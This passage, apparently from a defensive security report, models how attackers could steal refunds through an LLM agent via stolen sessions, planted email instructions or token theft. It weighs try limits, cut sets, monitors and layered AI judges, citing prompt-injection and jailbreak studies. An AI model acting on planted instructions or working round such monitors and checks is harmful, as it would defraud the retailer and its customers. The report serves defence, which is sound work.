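| Theft half as likely | 3.4% | 15.0% |

With 200 tries, almost every attacker who has a session succeeds, so the attack's overall chance of success is close to the 30% chance of theft. Halving the guardrail's failure rate barely changes it. An attacker with a session needs 14 tries for at least an even chance of getting past the original guardrail and 28 for the better one, and software can make 28 tries in minutes. Cutting the tries from 200 to 5 removes more than three quarters of the risk. The better guardrail is then worth having because it nearly halves the remaining risk.

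Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, found a similar pattern. They measured how often a small open model obeyed planted instructions and used the rates in a simulated agent with 13 tasks. An attacker with ten tries succeeded 99.8% of the time without a guardrail and 99.5% with one in the prompt. A monitor outside the model that allowed only the calls each task required reduced the attacker's success rate to 7.7%.

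Guardrails did better in their tests on a larger model. Marking untrusted text and adding a detector stopped all 156 attacks. However, the attacks did not adapt to the detector.

### Where to set the limit on tries

The retailer could end a session after five refused requests and lock the account until a colleague has spoken to the employee. Results from *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a prompt-injection contest, suggest that this limit would stop many attackers. Teams that beat a text classifier made an average of 89 submissions before their first success, and those that beat a language model acting as judge made an average of 506. But the standard deviations were larger, at 426 and 948, so a few persistent teams probably made many of the submissions, and others may have succeeded quickly.

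Approval requests need a limit too, because an attacker can keep asking until the reviewer makes a mistake. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a fully compromised agent with human review but no outside monitor. With unlimited requests, the agent always got a severe action approved. When the system refused everything after four requests in a task, the agent succeeded 73% of the time, and with a limit of one request it succeeded 17% of the time. The one-request limit also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 99.5% to 95.4%. The researchers assumed the reviewer's error rate, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

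Limits are harder to apply to strangers' emails, because an attacker can write from a new address each time. The retailer would have to count suspicious requests across everything the agent receives and pause store credit when there are too many. Anyone could then trigger the pause on purpose, though customers could still get refunds to their cards. Repeated attempts also attract attention. *LaCache* (2026), which presents a design for reusing a model's stored answers, describes an attack that would need about 164 planted entries for an even chance of success. Ordinary monitoring would be far more likely to detect that many than a few.

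### Repeated failures and repeated thefts

The formula treats each try as a fresh draw, but a fixed rule gives the same answer every time. Suppose the tool check is such a rule, and the 0.5 is the chance that it happens to allow the refund the attacker wants. If it blocks that refund, it blocks all 200 tries. His overall chance is then

0.3 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

which is 6.1% for five tries and 15% for 200. The monitor tested by Aljumaily and colleagues worked this way. Its 7.7% was one task in 13, in which the agent was allowed to write a report and the attacker wanted a false statement in it. More tries did not get him anything else.

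If the guardrail also gave the same answer every time, his chance would stay at 1.5% even after 200 tries. Real guardrails fall somewhere in between. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the original formula predicts, because his later tries are more likely to work than his first, so a limit on tries is especially useful against him.

The 30% ceiling also no longer holds if he can steal again. If he attempts ten thefts and gets five new tries with each stolen session, his chance of at least one improper refund rises from 6.8% to about 50%. With 200 tries per session, it would be 97%. The retailer should therefore have at least one limit that a new session doesn't reset, such as a daily cap on total store credit that applies however many sessions he steals.

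### The routes as a graph

The example covers only one route to the money. An attacker could also email hidden instructions, or steal the agent's payment token and call the payment service himself. On all three routes, he wants store credit at an address he controls.

```
Session theft (S) ──┐
                    ├──► Guardrail (G) ──► App check (A) ──┐
Planted email (E) ──┘                                      ├──► Payment rule (P) ──► Store credit
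Token theft (K) ───────────────────────────────────────────┘
```

The app check is code in the retailer's application that inspects each tool call before passing it on. The payment rule is a permission that the payment service itself enforces, such as allowing refunds only to the original card. A thief with the token bypasses the application, so only the payment rule applies to him.

A cut set is a set of steps such that blocking all of them closes every known route. Each set below is minimal, meaning that leaving out any step would reopen a route.

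| Cut set | What the retailer has to stop |
|---|---|
| {P} | Refunds as store credit, whoever requests them |
| {G, K} | Every manipulation of the model, and theft of the payment token |
| {A, K} | Every improper tool call in the application, and theft of the payment token |
| {S, E, K} | Every stolen session, every planted email and theft of the payment token |

Either the guardrail or the app check would be a cut set by itself if the token route didn't bypass both. Guardrails also sometimes fail, whereas a cut in the graph has to block its step every time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* makes the same distinction between a cut that exists mathematically and one that defenders can enforce. In its example, a hidden instruction can reach many agents by several routes. One reliable authorization check outside the agents would stop the attack on every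 route. Without that check, defenders might have to verify software releases, control what agents save and stop agents from infecting one another, all at once.

The original-card rule is a cut set because every route ends at the payment service and the rule applies to every identity that can reach it. The retailer's existing $200 approval limit isn't one, since a thief with an employee's session can approve the refund himself. The original-card rule would stop being a cut set if someone could switch it off, because an attacker who stole that person's account would have a fourth route, which the retailer would also have to block.

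A cut set also applies to only one attacker goal. The original-card rule, for example, does not protect customers' addresses in the order database, so defenders need a separate graph for attacks on those addresses.

Inside the application, a check can fail because it covers only part of a tool call. *PACE* (2026) gives an exact condition. Let *e* be the step that runs the call, *A*\* the set of arguments that untrusted or protected data can reach, and *S* the steps that the defender cuts. The cuts hit every unsafe path if and only if

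*e* ∈ *S* or *A*\* ⊆ *S*

The defender must block either the call itself or every argument that untrusted input can affect. If an email can influence both the order number and the refund address, checking only the address still lets an attacker manipulate the order number. This condition covers only calls that go through the agent, so it does not protect against a stolen token used outside it.

The retailer's graph is small enough to solve by hand. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* points out that finding the least disruptive cut set is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large case. More seriously, nobody can list all the dangerous routes in an agent system in advance. The paper therefore assigns a fixed cutting point to each kind of stored text. Its scheme blocks untrusted changes to configuration files when the agent tries to write them. It lets the agent write ordinary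 files but keeps suspect ones away from any model with powerful tools. It lets the agent read web pages, then reduces what the agent can do.

### Who can break each stage

The stages differ in how reliably they can be broken and in who can break them. In this section, the deploying company is the customer of the provider or builder. The retailer built its own agent, so it is both builder and deploying company, but a small shop that bought a finished agent would depend on the vendor for most changes.

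| Stage | How reliably it can be broken | Main cost | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | Partly. Someone working through a live session gets past most controls | Engineering time and less convenient logins | Builder for the agent's tokens, deploying company for its staff |
| Prompt injection | Never completely | Constant updates as attacks change | Model provider, with filters from the builder |
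| Jailbreaking | Often, but not against every persistent attacker | Retraining | Model provider |
| Persistence | Reliably in memory, if the agent saves nothing from untrusted text | An agent that forgets useful facts | Builder |
| Lateral movement | Partly, with separate identities and isolated agents | More accounts and connections to manage | Builder and deploying company |
| Tool misuse | Reliably, where a fixed rule can describe the harm | Tasks the agent can no longer do | Builder, deploying company and the tool's own provider |
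| Exfiltration | Well, if outsiders can't read any approved destination | Fewer sites and recipients | Builder and deploying company |

Controls that are easy to add often take more work later. *The Promptware Kill Chain* rates filters as easy to add but hard to maintain, because they need updates for each new kind of attack. Locking an agent's plan before it reads untrusted text takes more work at the start and little afterwards. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, and one seems generous. The researchers count separating instructions from data as prevention, but splitting the work between two models left the gap that CaMeL was built to close.

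The model provider is the only party that can retrain the model, and its improvements reach every customer. But it doesn't know what each customer has connected to the model, and it can't decide which refunds the retailer should allow. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a study of the EU's AI Act, argues that the provider is best placed to prevent forbidden content, but that some risks arise only from an agent's particular tools and surroundings.

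The retailer doesn't control everything on its side either. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes agents whose model, hosting, tools and application code come from different parties. The most useful cut in the graph is at the payment service, which another company may run. If that company doesn't let the retailer restrict refunds to the original card, the retailer must use a weaker cut set or change suppliers.

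### Who is accountable when a stage fails

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) assigns responsibilities in a case where prompt injection makes a chatbot reveal personal information from a database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for isolating customers' systems from each other. The application developer is responsible for guardrails, input checks and access controls, and the deploying organisation for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may access and preparing for incidents.

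CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each activity, but in its own example the deploying organisation decides which data the chatbot may reach and the developer builds the controls that enforce that decision. If the chatbot has too much access, each can blame the other unless they have written down who had to check it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) adds an "Agent Owner", who is accountable for everything the agent does and can't delegate that accountability. Naming an owner settles who must act after a failure, but it doesn't give that owner the power to change someone else's model or payment service.

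*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that developers often leave security to the model, with only vague prompts to guide it, or to users who can't fully judge the risks. It recommends ready-made protections, such as a secure sandbox that a developer can add with a simple call. Such protections would help small developers more than another list of duties.

### The case for several layers

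The retailer can't rely on a single cut, because someone may find a route that isn't in its graph or make a mistake in its payment rule. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares defence in depth to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only when the holes line up. Nuclear plants combine reliable equipment with monitoring and emergency plans for this reason.

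Layers that share a weakness may add little protection. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on 560 agent actions that a safety system should block. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with about 1.1% if their errors had been independent. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% alone but 1.3% when combined with one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

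Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

Here *P* is the share of actions that every layer misses, and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. For the two judges, ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 is about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of a layer. Under a stricter count, which treats passing a case to a person as a miss, pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and rules with a judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1.

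Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the whole defence. Adding a set of rules cut the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1% on the stricter count, but the new rules stopped nothing that had got past three judges and the original rules. Yang also developed the rule system. No attacker adapted to any of the layers, so the judges' and rules' misses may not stay nearly independent against someone who looks for actions that both miss.

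Judges may fail together because they tend to miss the same kinds of attack, or because some attacks are hard for any judge to recognise. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that 71% of the association between the failures of different jailbreak defences reflected how hard each forbidden behaviour was to get from the undefended model. If difficulty is the main cause, buying the second judge from another company won't help much. Yang's judges from different companies still failed together.

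The retailer would also be at greater risk if its guardrail and tool check shared a weakness. Suppose the tool check were a second AI model that approved every request that got past the guardrail. Each try would then succeed with probability 0.1 instead of 0.05, and the attacker's chance of success with five tries would rise from 6.8% to 12.3%.

The retailer should therefore prefer a layer that works differently from the ones it has, and then test all the layers together. Fixed rules aren't always better. Yang's rules, which search for patterns in the text of an action, missed 52.9% when applied to actions from areas they weren't written for. A payment rule that allows refunds only to the original card avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack.
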